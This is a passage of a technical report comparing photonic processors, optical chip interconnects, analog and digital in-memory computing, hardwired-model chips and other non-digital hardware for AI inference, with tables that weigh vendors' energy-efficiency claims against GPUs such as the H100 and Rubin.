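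| Lithium niobate (September 2026) | 16 × 16 | 8.2 bits, looser measure | BERT-mini 90.5%, against 93% digital | 25.6, assumed | 24 | input modulators only |
| Nvidia H100 | – | 8-bit | – | 2,000 | 2.9 | whole GPU with its memory |
| Nvidia Rubin | – | 8-bit | – | 17,500 | 7.6–9.7 | whole GPU with its memory |

Reported efficiency is higher when the power figure includes fewer parts of the system. Lightmatter's is the only one of the photonic systems with reported electrical power for a complete multi-chip processor that runs standard networks, and its efficiency is lower than the H100's at 8 bits. The Heidelberg figure includes most of the electronics, but the array is too small to spread their power over many MACs.

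### Language models on photonic hardware

Photonic hardware has begun to run language models of a useful size, though digital electronics always do part of the work. Zhou and colleagues report that a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights produced accurate tokens in their tests. The British company Lumai says it runs a model with 70 billion weights, 140 times as many.

Lumai states in *A first for optical compute running billion parameter LLMs in real time* that its Iris Nova server runs Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights in real time. The server multiplies matrices with light that travels through open space instead of along a flat chip, and a digital processor handles control and software. Brown (2026), in *Optical computing system runs billion-parameter LLMs in real time*, repeats the company's claim of up to 90 per cent lower energy use than conventional designs but gives no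 measurement to support it.

Such a saving would be hard to achieve in decoding. In the previous section's example of a model this size on an H200, total energy use would fall by only about a third even if arithmetic used no energy, because memory uses the rest.

Lumai could come closer to 90 per cent during prefill, where memory matters much less. This fits Brown's report that Lumai's promise of cheap tokens applies to workloads limited by arithmetic. Lightmatter also accepts that moving data limits the savings from more efficient computing.

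The German company Q.ANT also combines light with conventional chips. In June 2026 it ran a recurrent network and an image-generating network called a diffusion model on its second-generation photonic processor, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*. In November it ran a large language model on a newer version together with an AMD GPU. The photonic part now also computes Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves of different frequencies (Peddie 2026, *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light*). Because the GPU did part of the work in the language model run, Q.ANT would need to measure the GPU running the same model alone to show whether light saves energy.

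None of these companies or research groups has published a convincing test in which a photonic system produces more tokens than an electronic one for the same amount of electricity. Such a test would run the same model on both, with the same accuracy and response time for each user, and count all the electricity drawn from the wall, including that used by the lasers, converters, memory, host processor and cooling.

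## Photonic products and optical links between chips

Data centres already use large amounts of photonic hardware, but nearly all of it moves data between chips and does no arithmetic. Customers can order a photonic processor from Q.ANT or arrange a trial of one from Lumai, though the only known users so far are a few research centres and one cloud company. The makers rarely say which processor their efficiency claims are based on.

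### Why copper loses energy with distance

A chip sends a bit by changing the voltage on a wire. On a short wire, most of the energy goes into charging the wire, so the energy per bit grows in proportion to the wire's length. On longer wires at high data rates, the signal also fades. Fast-changing currents crowd into a thin layer at the surface of the copper, which raises its resistance, and the insulation turns part of the signal into heat.

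Each centimetre of copper wire removes the same fraction of the remaining signal. If a track on a circuit board loses half a decibel, or 11 per cent of the signal's power, per centimetre, about 32 per cent of the power survives 10 centimetres, 10 per cent survives 20, and 1 per cent survives 40. Over longer distances, the transmitter has to drive the wire harder, and the receiver needs more circuitry to recover the bits. Higher data rates increase the loss per centimetre, which shortens the useful length of a copper link.

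Glass fibre loses only a few tenths of a decibel per kilometre, so a signal that crosses a 100-metre hall loses less than 1 per cent of its strength. An optical link uses most of its energy in the laser, modulator and detector at its two ends, and the amount hardly depends on distance. Copper is therefore better over a few millimetres and light over many metres, and the two now compete at the distances in between.

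Optical links also avoid the precision problem of photonic processors, in which any noise in the light adds error to the result. A link's receiver only has to tell a few levels of brightness apart, and error-correcting codes repair occasional mistakes.

### Moving the optics next to the chip

Most optical links in data centres use pluggable transceivers, small modules that slot into the front of a switch. The electrical signal degrades as it crosses the circuit board from the switch chip to the module, so the module often needs its own signal processor to restore it. Co-packaged optics converts the signal to light inside the same package as the chip. This shortens the electrical path to a few centimetres or less and removes the need to restore the signal.

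According to Nvidia's 2025 figures, co-packaged optics cut the power needed for a link carrying 1.6 terabits a second by more than two thirds, from about 30 watts with a pluggable transceiver to 9 watts. This lowers the energy per bit from 19 to 5.6 picojoules, which is close to the energy of reading a bit from DRAM. Nvidia's Quantum-X switch uses co-packaged optics and handles 115 terabits a second. Broadcom announced in October 2025 that it was shipping a co-packaged switch chip for 102 terabits a second, and claimed a similar saving.

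The effect on a whole data centre is smaller. If a GPU's traffic passes through six 1.6-terabit modules on its way across a large network, cutting each module's power from 30 watts to 9 saves 126 watts, or 5 to 7 per cent of a Rubin GPU's estimated power. Repairs also become harder, because a technician can swap a failed pluggable module in seconds but cannot easily replace optics inside a chip package. Designers often keep the lasers, which are among the parts most likely to fail, in a separate unit.

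### Lightmatter's change of order

Three MIT researchers founded Lightmatter in 2017 to compute with light. The company presented its Envise photonic processor in 2020. In 2021 it introduced Passage, a photonic platform for connecting chips, and decided to solve the interconnect problem before returning to computation. It opened its April 2025 announcement of a working photonic processor by saying that "today, the problem to solve is interconnecting millions of chips".

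The roadmap in Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* also puts optical links before photonic computing. Passage optics near the processor package enter production deployments in 2026, and co-packaged versions follow in 2027. A complete system that includes photonic computing comes in 2030 or later. Lightmatter offers only a sign-up form for updates on Envise.

Lightmatter's Passage carries up to 114 terabits (about 14 terabytes) a second, about two thirds of the 22 terabytes a second that Nvidia gives for the eight HBM4 stacks on a Rubin GPU. Lightmatter publishes no energy per bit with the 114-terabit figure. Passage stacks photonic circuits in layers with the electronics, so signals can leave from anywhere on a chip's surface. In an ordinary package, signals leave from the edges, where their connections compete with HBM for space.

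Lightmatter advertises 262 trillion operations per watt for Envise, but the figures in its own announcement work out to 0.82 trillion operations a second per watt, about 320 times less. The advertised figure is exactly four times the processor's reported speed of 65.5 trillion operations a second, so it may be a speed labelled with the wrong unit.

Investors have put far more money into links than into photonic arithmetic:

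- Lightmatter reached a valuation of $4.4 billion in 2024.
- Lumilens, an optical networking company, launched in August with $900 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Optical networking startup Lumilens launches with $900M in funding* (2026).
- Celero raised $275 million at a valuation of over $3 billion, although Dina (2026), in *Celero raises $275m to wire AI chips together with light*, reports that it has neither production nor customers yet.

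By comparison, Ceres, which wants to compute with light, raised $65 million in December.

Headlines often blur the difference between optical links and photonic computing. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) describes work at Peking University that raised the speed of AI inference more than 100-fold. The team linked programmable electronic chips through a silicon photonic transceiver running at 400 gigabits a second. The electronic chips did all the arithmetic, so the result is evidence for optical interconnect and the team's algorithms, not for photonic computing.

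### Photonic processors for sale and on trial

| Company | Available in December 2026 | Users | Main claim | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumai | Iris Nova server, for evaluation | ARIA's inference lab (announced) | up to 90% less energy | unnamed GPUs |
| Q.ANT | rack server with several processors | two German supercomputing centres, IONOS pilot | up to 30 times the energy efficiency | unnamed processors |
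| Lightelligence | PACE, a demonstration system | none announced | 117 times as fast on one task | Nvidia RTX 3080 |
| Ceres (formerly Opticore) | nothing yet | none | up to 100 times the energy efficiency | unnamed processors |

Lumai, a spin-out from the University of Oxford, has offered its Iris Nova server for evaluation since April. The 90 per cent figure that trade publications repeat comes from Lumai (2026), which describes the baseline only as "conventional architectures". According to Harold, in *Lumai's free-space bet on optical inference*, the optics multiply by a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048, far larger than any array on a photonic chip. The converters therefore use only a small share of the energy. But the array holds only 4.2 million weights, so a model with 70 billion weights has to be loaded in about 16,700 pieces. Each piece must be used for many tokens before the next one replaces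 it, which is why Lumai concentrates on prefill.

The most important trial is at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research. ARIA "will deploy" Lumai's servers, according to a company press release of 3 November on Photonics Online, although the release is titled *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*. CommonAI, the non-profit organisation that runs the lab, plans to test the servers on real workloads alongside existing systems, with standard power and cooling. ARIA's chief science and technology officer called Lumai's the most mature optical platform the agency had evaluated. ARIA has not announced any results from the lab.

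The same release claims at least 16 times the energy efficiency per inference when Iris handles prefill and ordinary chips handle decoding. This is difficult to achieve because, even if optical prefill used no energy, decoding could have accounted for at most a sixteenth of the original total. In the earlier H200 example, a MAC uses about three times as much energy in decoding as in prefill, so the prompt would have to be at least 45 times as long as the answer. For a request with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, prefill that used no energy would make the whole system only 3.7 times as efficient.

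In *Even OpenAI Is Pointing to Optical Computing. We've Already Built It*, Burr (2026), Lumai's head of product, puts the saving at roughly tenfold against "GPU-based equivalents". Burr calls Iris "deployable today" and presents it as a complement to GPUs, but does not name the GPU or give the prompt length or the complete system's power for this comparison.

Q.ANT is further along commercially. In November 2025 it began taking orders for a 19-inch server with several second-generation processors and a conventional host computer, with deliveries due in the first half of 2026, according to Q.ANT (2025). The Leibniz and Jülich supercomputing centres run its hardware for research. Q.ANT (2026) names its first commercial customer as the hosting company IONOS, whose pilot had started by November. The company plans to sell systems that combine its two latest processors in the second half of 2027.

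Q.ANT's claim of up to 30 times the energy efficiency and 50 times the performance of "conventional processors" comes from internal benchmarks. Converge Digest's *Q.ANT's photonic AI hardware debuts in production* reports the same numbers in its coverage of the first installation at Leibniz, before the second generation came out. The second generation used a sixth of the first one's energy on typical workloads, so if the claim had been accurate for the first processor, the efficiency figure for the second should have been much higher.

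That sixfold reduction comes from tests at Leibniz. Q.ANT's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) reports it together with 25 times faster inference on ResNet-18. Both results compare Q.ANT's processor with its predecessor. They show quick progress, but the predecessor's energy use is unknown, so it's unclear whether the new processor uses less energy than a GPU.

The language model that Q.ANT ran in November used optical Fourier transforms in place of an attention layer, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, so it differed from a standard transformer. A fair comparison would have to check that the altered model answers as well as the original and then measure the energy both use.

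TechInsights' *Lightelligence Demos Optical Compute* reports Lightelligence's claim that its PACE system solved an Ising problem 117 times as fast as Nvidia's RTX 3080, a gaming graphics card. Lightelligence chose the task partly because it needs much less software than AI inference. A GPU is a weak baseline for this task.

*Metadevices that compute* (2026) lists PACE at 8.19 trillion operations a second and 2.38 trillion per watt, or 4.21 trillion per watt without the lasers. The lasers therefore account for about 43 per cent of PACE's 3.4 watts. With the lasers included, PACE is slightly less efficient than the H100 at 8 bits, although PACE works with one-bit inputs and its figure may cover less of the system.

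In Physics World's *Optical chipmaker focuses on high performance computing*, Lightelligence's chief executive, Yichen Shen, says the company also uses light to carry data to its electronic chips. Shen expects hybrids of optics and electronics to last for at least a few decades, because nobody has solved the problem of optical memory.

Ceres has no commercial product. It plans to show a live language model in March 2027, let partners evaluate chips in early 2028 and reach volume production late that year, according to *Silicon photonics startup Ceres raises $65M to accelerate AI inference* (Wheatley, 2026). Each detector in its 256 by 256 array adds up 1,000 products before an ADC reads the total, so at 20 billion pulses a second each ADC only needs to run at 20 megahertz. The DACs and modulators that feed the array still have to run at the full pulse rate.

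Companies at this stage often claim hundredfold gains. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that Neurophos, another American company, claims its prototypes are up to 100 times as fast as today's AI chips.

### What slows adoption

Yield is harder to manage in a large analog array than in a GPU, which can keep working with some of its identical units switched off. If each of the 65,536 detector units in an array like Ceres's had a 99.99 per cent chance of working, only about one chip in 700 would have no faults. At 99.999 per cent, about half would. Hamerly reported that every component worked across 256 by 100 channels, which is encouraging but covers only about two fifths of the array. Spare rows could help, but they take up space and need their own electronics.

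Packaging adds further losses. Lightmatter had to align photonic and electronic chips vertically in a package of six. The array that Hamerly presented joins a silicon chip to lithium niobate modulators, which standard chip factories do not normally make. Semiconductor Today's *Ceres emerges from stealth with $65m* nevertheless describes the planned product as fully suited to ordinary chip production, so Ceres may have to change the modulators or buy them separately. Q.ANT makes its lithium niobate chips on a pilot line in Stuttgart, which is enough for trials but not for the volumes in which Nvidia sells GPUs. Growing sales of co-packaged optics should make some of this easier, since those products also need lasers, fibre connections and stacked chips.

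A photonic processor also has to stay calibrated. Lightmatter needed dedicated circuits to stabilise each of its roughly one million photonic elements, because their behaviour changes with temperature. Zaijun Chen, chief executive of Ceres, told Wheatley that the lenses and mirrors in free-space optics often fall out of alignment under heavy workloads. Chen competes with Lumai, which says its servers fit into ordinary air-cooled racks. A long run at ARIA's lab would test both claims.

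Many of Nvidia's rivals have failed because most AI developers already use its CUDA programming tools. Jon Peddie Research's *Remember optical computing* notes that Q.ANT lets developers write in familiar languages such as Python and C++ and translates the programs for them. Q.ANT released its development kit as open source in September, with a simulator for people who have no photonic hardware. Lightmatter's processor runs programs written in PyTorch and TensorFlow. These tools make it easier to try a photonic processor, but a company that adopts one still has to divide each model's computation between light and electronics and recheck its accuracy.

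GPUs keep improving. GeekRadar found a figure of 250 trillion operations a second per watt on Ceres's website, compared with an unnamed GPU. If that is the basis of the hundredfold claim, the GPU performs about 2.5 trillion operations a second per watt, close to the 2022 H100 at 8 bits. Ceres's figure is only 26 to 33 times Rubin's. If GPUs become 40 per cent more efficient each year, the advantage will shrink to 13 to 17 times by late 2028, when Ceres hopes to start volume production. Ceres's figure also describes the speed of the arithmetic, without stating the precision or which parts the power covers, whereas Rubin's includes the whole GPU and its memory.

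## Other ways to multiply matrices outside digital logic

Photonic processors compete with GPUs and with other unconventional hardware. Their closest competitor is analog in-memory computing, which multiplies matrices with electric currents inside the memory that stores the weights. It needs the same kinds of converters as photonics, but its best chips store weights thousands of times more densely. Other designs keep the arithmetic digital and do it inside the memory, or build one model's weights permanently into a chip. Devices that compute with sound, spin waves or superconductors are far less developed.

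### Adding currents on a shared wire

Analog computers are older than digital ones and were originally used to solve differential equations. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains that an analog machine that tolerates small errors can compute only what a digital one can. The case for analog hardware therefore rests on speed and energy use.

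The current through a memory cell equals the voltage across it times its conductance, a measure of how easily current flows. If the voltage represents an input and the conductance a weight, the current is their product. Cells connected to the same wire add their currents, so one wire adds up all the products for one output. The example layer from the background section, with weights 2 and 1 in the first row and −1 and 3 in the second, would work like this:

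- The inputs 4 and 5 become 0.4 and 0.5 volts.
- Cells of 20 and 10 microsiemens represent the weights 2 and 1. They pass 8 and 5 microamperes, and the wire they share carries 13.
- Conductance cannot be negative, so the second output needs two wires. A cell of 30 microsiemens passes 15 microamperes onto the positive wire, and a cell of 10 microsiemens passes 4 onto the negative one. The difference is 11.

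An ADC then reads each wire. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) identifies three sources of error. The DACs round the inputs. The cells' conductances differ from the intended values, fluctuate between readings and change over time. The ADCs round the outputs and cut off any outside their range. Precise ADCs use too much area and energy, so designers usually settle for less precise ones, as they do in photonic processors.

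### Cells that drift

Phase-change cells use the same kind of material as some photonic crossbars but are read with an electric current instead of light. The glassy part of the material slowly becomes more resistive, so the conductance falls. If every conductance in the example fell by 5 per cent, the outputs would be 12.35 and 10.45, and dividing both by 0.95 would correct them. Real cells drift by different amounts, so no single correction removes all of the error. Resistive memory, in which voltage pulses change the resistance of a thin oxide layer, also has programming errors and noise.

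Karfakis and Gupta simulated what these errors do to Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, on resistive memory with 6-bit ADCs. One day after programming, its average benchmark score had fallen from 74.4 to 27.0 per cent. They raised it to 72.2 per cent without retraining the model or changing the hardware. Their method subtracts a fixed average from the inputs and adds its contribution back digitally. It also mixes the rows and columns of the weight matrix so that no single value is much larger than the rest, and undoes the mixing afterwards.

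For example, if four outputs are 8, 0, 0 and 0, the ADCs must cover values up to 8. Mixing the outputs, by adding and subtracting them in different combinations and halving the results, gives 4, 4, 4 and 4. The ADCs then need only half the range, so their steps can be half as large. Outliers among the weights cause a similar problem, because the largest weight determines how much of the conductance range the others can use.

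Better cells would also reduce the errors. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (Syed, Coccia and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM phase-change cell with a precision approaching 6 bits, in which an extra thin film suppresses the fluctuations.

### The densest analog chip

IBM and the memory maker Micron have built the analog chip with by far the most weights per square millimetre. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos et al., 2026) describes a 14-nanometre logic chip bonded to a wafer of 3D flash memory. Each weight takes four flash cells, because both weights and inputs can be negative, and each cell holds one of 16 conductances. The chip has four arrays of 512 by 256 weights in each of 48 layers, or about 25 million weights in all, served by circuits that cover 5 square millimetres. Only one layer computes at a time, and a pass takes 360 nanoseconds.

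The team loaded an image-recognition network with 11 million weights. The chip did the matrix multiplications and software did the rest. The network classified 95.96 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 96.39 per cent in software alone. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories instead of ten, it scored 76.6 per cent, compared with 79.8. The errors were about as large as those from an exact calculation with 8-bit inputs and 3-bit weights.

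Older analog chips were often more efficient but packed their weights less than a tenth as densely. For example, a flash chip from 2022 held about 80 million weights but covered 190 square millimetres. *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* (Wan, Kubendran and colleagues, 2022) described an early chip for small devices. The table uses Narayanan and colleagues' comparison, which counts a MAC as two operations.

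| Chip | Array | Weights | Test and loss of accuracy | Trillion operations a second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older type of flash, 2022 | 1,024 × 1,024 | 80 million | detecting body poses, loss not stated | 5.2 |
| IBM phase-change, 2023 | 512 × 512 | 8.9 million | speech recognition, 0.9% | 20 |
| IBM phase-change, 2023 | 256 × 256 | 4.2 million | CIFAR-10, 0.86% | 9.8 |
| Resistive memory, 2025 | 256 × 64 | 65,536 | handwritten digits, 1.6% | 20.7 |
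| IBM and Micron flash, 2026 | 512 × 256 | 25 million | CIFAR-10, 0.43% | 4.2 |

These efficiencies cover only the arrays and the circuits around them. Rubin does 15 to 19 trillion 4-bit operations a second per watt, counting its memory's power. The flash chip would therefore be less efficient on arithmetic alone, but it has the advantage of never having to move its weights.

That advantage matters most in decoding. In the earlier example, an H200 serving 62 users needs about 6 joules per step to read its HBM and 3 for arithmetic. Flash arrays with the measured efficiency would do the same MACs with about 2 joules. The HBM would then deliver only the keys and values, which takes 3.2 joules, so the total would fall by roughly 40 per cent, from about 9 joules to 5.3. A photonic processor could save at most a third, because it would still read its weights from HBM. The comparison leaves out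 the energy needed to move results between flash chips, and a model with 70 billion weights would need about 17 of them, each 800 square millimetres.

Converters limit analog memory as they limit photonics. The flash cells cover only about 0.25 of the 5 square millimetres, and ADCs, input drivers, buffers and control circuits take up the rest. The arrays are somewhat larger than those on photonic chips, so each conversion covers more multiplications. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix fills 128 flash arrays and produces 32,768 partial outputs for each input vector, an eighth as many as on photonic arrays with N = 64.

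The flash chip stores about 5 million weights per square millimetre, compared with about 2,000 for a photonic crossbar. SRAM on TSMC's N2 process can hold nearly as many 8-bit weights as the flash chip in the same area, but it does no arithmetic. The flash cells alone are about 20 times denser than the complete chip, so smaller converters would raise its density considerably. Rewriting the weights is slow because the chip must erase a whole block and then program its cells one by one. Both matrices in attention change with every input, so attention has to run on digital circuits.

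### Adding charge instead of current

The current through a transistor or memory cell depends on temperature and small manufacturing differences, whereas the charge on a capacitor depends mainly on its dimensions, which chip factories control well. In a capacitor-based design, SRAM stores the weights as ordinary bits. Each cell multiplies one input bit by one weight bit and charges its capacitor only if both are 1. Connecting all the capacitors in a column averages their voltages. If three out of four are charged, the column settles at three quarters of the supply voltage, which represents a sum of 3.

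This design still needs ADCs. The array in *Fully Row/Column-Parallel In-Memory Computing SRAM Macro* has 1,152 rows and 256 columns. Even with one-bit numbers, each column can produce 1,153 different sums, but the array's 8-bit ADCs can distinguish only 256 levels. The array is still very efficient, at 5,796 trillion operations a second per watt. If that figure counts one-bit operations, as is common in this field, the equivalent for 8-bit numbers is about 90 trillion, because an 8-bit multiplication takes 64 one-bit multiplications.

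The American company EnCharge has turned the idea into a product. EnCharge (2025) gives a figure of 150 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt for MACs on a 16-nanometre process and projects 375 trillion on a newer one. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company's laptop accelerator, the EN100, offers up to 200 trillion operations a second within 8.25 watts. That is 24 trillion per watt, about a sixth of the figure for the MACs alone. If the 200 trillion refers to 8-bit operations, the EN100 is still 2.5 to 3 times as efficient as Rubin at 8 bits. SiliconANGLE also wrote that the larger version, at about one petaflop, matches Nvidia's most advanced GPUs, but the B200 was already 4.5 times as fast at 8 bits.

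Efficiency is often much lower for the complete system than for the arithmetic alone. *A Fully Analog Computing-in-memory Macro with INT8-MAC Operations for Edge-AI Device* describes a chip that passes analog signals directly from layer to layer, without ADCs in between. It reaches 1,880 trillion operations a second per watt for MACs but only 117 trillion for the whole system. *Computing at the Edge Enabled by Indoor Photovoltaics and Ferroelectrics* (2026) includes a survey of in-memory chips and warns that most published figures "cannot be taken at face value", because some count only the analog part of a chip and others count all of it.

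EnCharge describes its technology as optimised for computing, not storage. SRAM is too bulky to hold a large model, so a capacitor-based chip still has to load the weights from DRAM and still faces the memory wall.

### Digital arithmetic inside or beside memory

Designers can also put digital circuits among the memory cells. Small multipliers sit next to the SRAM that stores the weights, and a tree of adders sums their products exactly. This removes the noise and the ADCs. Narayanan and colleagues include one such design from 2026 in their comparison, a 16-nanometre circuit that does 1,024 MACs every 1.3 nanoseconds. At 8 bits it does 62.8 trillion operations a second per watt, 6 to 8 times as many as Rubin. The original paper's title gives 444 trillion, presumably at a lower precision.

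Storage is again the weakness, because the circuit holds about 140,000 weights per square millimetre, which would be 112 million on a chip of 800 square millimetres. A larger model has to reload its weights constantly, and the 62.8 trillion figure excludes the energy for doing so. Reading an 8-bit weight from DRAM takes about 40 picojoules, as much as 1,250 of this circuit's MACs. With 62 users sharing each weight, as in the decoding example, loading the weights would use about 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

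Samsung and SK Hynix have both built DRAM chips with multipliers between the blocks of memory cells, which shortens the path from the weights to the arithmetic. The multipliers take up space that could hold more memory, and transistors made on a DRAM process are slower than those made on a logic process. HBM4 may ease the speed problem because the bottom chip in each stack can now use a logic process, but data still has to travel down through the stack to reach it.

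### Chips with the weights built in

A chip that runs only one model does not need to fetch weights. Multiplying by a fixed number is also simpler than general multiplication. In binary, multiplying by 4 only requires rearranging wires, and multiplying by 5 takes one addition, because 5x = 4x + x.

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, has built such a chip for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The chip, HC1, covers 815 square millimetres on TSMC's 6-nanometre process and has 53 billion transistors, according to Taalas. That is 6.6 transistors per weight, about as many as SRAM needs to store one bit. Co-founder Ljubisa Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip generates 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times as fast as the best competitor, with a tenth of the power.

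HC1 is exceptionally fast, but a GPU that serves many users at once closes much of the gap in energy per token. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives the power of one card as about 250 watts, so each token takes 15 millijoules if 17,000 tokens a second is the card's total output. An H200 that serves the same model to 100 users, with 1,500 tokens of context each and 8-bit weights, could read its memory fast enough for about 27,000 tokens a second in total, or 26 millijoules per token at its rated 700 watts. Real systems reach about 30 per cent of peak memory bandwidth, which raises this to nearly 90 millijoules. By this estimate HC1 uses between a sixth and a half as much energy per token and gives each user answers at least 60 times faster.

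Taalas gave up some quality and most of the flexibility for this speed. HC1 stores its weights in 3 and 6 bits, and Bajic acknowledges that it answers less well than the GPU version. Customers can adjust the model only through small add-on matrices, which the chip keeps in SRAM together with the keys and values of each conversation. A new model needs a new chip, which takes about two months. At HC1's density, a model the size of DeepSeek R1 (671 billion weights) would need about 84 chips, each with a different part of the model built in. Taalas planned to move to standard 4-bit numbers and a denser design in its second generation.

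In August AMD agreed to buy Taalas, whose technology it plans to combine with its Instinct GPUs (AMD, 2026). The purchase closed in November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*).

Other proposals differ in how much of a model they fix in hardware. *Exstill* (2026) proposes a chip with a fixed architecture and weights that users can load, so a new model with the same architecture needs only a new training run. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes replaceable cartridges, each with one model built in. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes encoding the weights in the routes of a chip's metal wires and projects 1,047 times the H100's energy efficiency, though the chip is only a design. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) goes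 furthest, proposing materials, including optical ones, whose structure would carry out most of a network's computation.

### Sound, spin waves and superconductors

Sound waves can multiply matrices in a device that mixes frequencies. To calculate 2 × 4 + 1 × 5, the weights 2 and 1 set the strengths of two tones, and the inputs, in reverse order as 5 and 4, set the strengths of two others. The mixing produces a tone at the sum of each pair of frequencies. With suitable spacing, the products 2 × 4 and 1 × 5 land on the same frequency and add up to 13. *Frequency-domain Parallel Computing Using Single On-Chip Nonlinear Acoustic-wave Device* (2024) measured products of 4 by 4 matrices this way. The tones were 100 hertz apart, and telling them apart takes about 10 milliseconds, so the device did roughly 6,400 MACs a second. *Acoustic neural networks* (2025) reports up to 95 per cent accuracy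 on spoken digits, but only in a simulation of passive acoustic parts.

Spin waves are ripples in the magnetic alignment of a material. They interfere like light but have much shorter wavelengths at the same frequency, so devices that use them could be smaller. *Nanoscale Magnonic Neurons* (2025) simulated a magnetic disk that scatters spin waves differently depending on their strength, which would provide the nonlinear step that optical devices perform poorly. Spin-wave research still focuses on single neurons, as in *An all-magnonic neuron with tunable fading memory* (2025), and on circuits that connect them.

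Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance and can switch in picoseconds using around 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Many must be kept at about 4 kelvin. Removing one joule of heat at that temperature takes at least (300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74 joules of work at room temperature, and real refrigerators need several times more, which cancels much of the energy saving. Dense superconducting memory is also hard to make. *Development of a Neuromorphic Network Using BioSFQ Circuits* (2024) is about networks that imitate nerve cells, and *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) describes a generative model and superconducting hardware designed together. Nobody has reported running a large language model on a superconducting chip.

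### The alternatives compared

The table orders the approaches roughly by maturity. The efficiencies count a MAC as two operations, except for EnCharge's, whose counting method is unclear. HC1's figure is its rate while generating text, and the others are peak rates.

| Approach | Stage in December 2026 | Best measured or advertised result | Trillion operations a second per watt | How the weights change |
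|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights built into the chip | working chip with a trial service | Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens a second per user | 1.1, whole card | new chip |
| Capacitor-based analog | announced product | 200 trillion operations a second (advertised) | 24, whole card | quickly, but from DRAM |
| Photonic processor | servers on sale or on trial | ResNet-18 at 97.8% of digital accuracy (Lightmatter) | 0.8–1.7, processor and light | nanoseconds to milliseconds |
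| Digital arithmetic in SRAM | research chips | 1,024 8-bit MACs every 1.3 ns | 63, without reloading weights | quickly, but from DRAM |
| Phase-change or resistive analog | research chips | speech recognition with 0.9% loss | 10–21, arrays only | slowly, and they drift |
| Flash analog | research chip | CIFAR-10 at 99.6% of digital accuracy | 4.2, arrays only | slowly, in blocks |
| Superconducting circuits | designs and test circuits | no large network | not stated | – |
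| Sound | single device | product of two 4 × 4 matrices | not stated | with each input |
| Spin waves | single neurons, often simulated | no matrix product of useful size | not stated | – |
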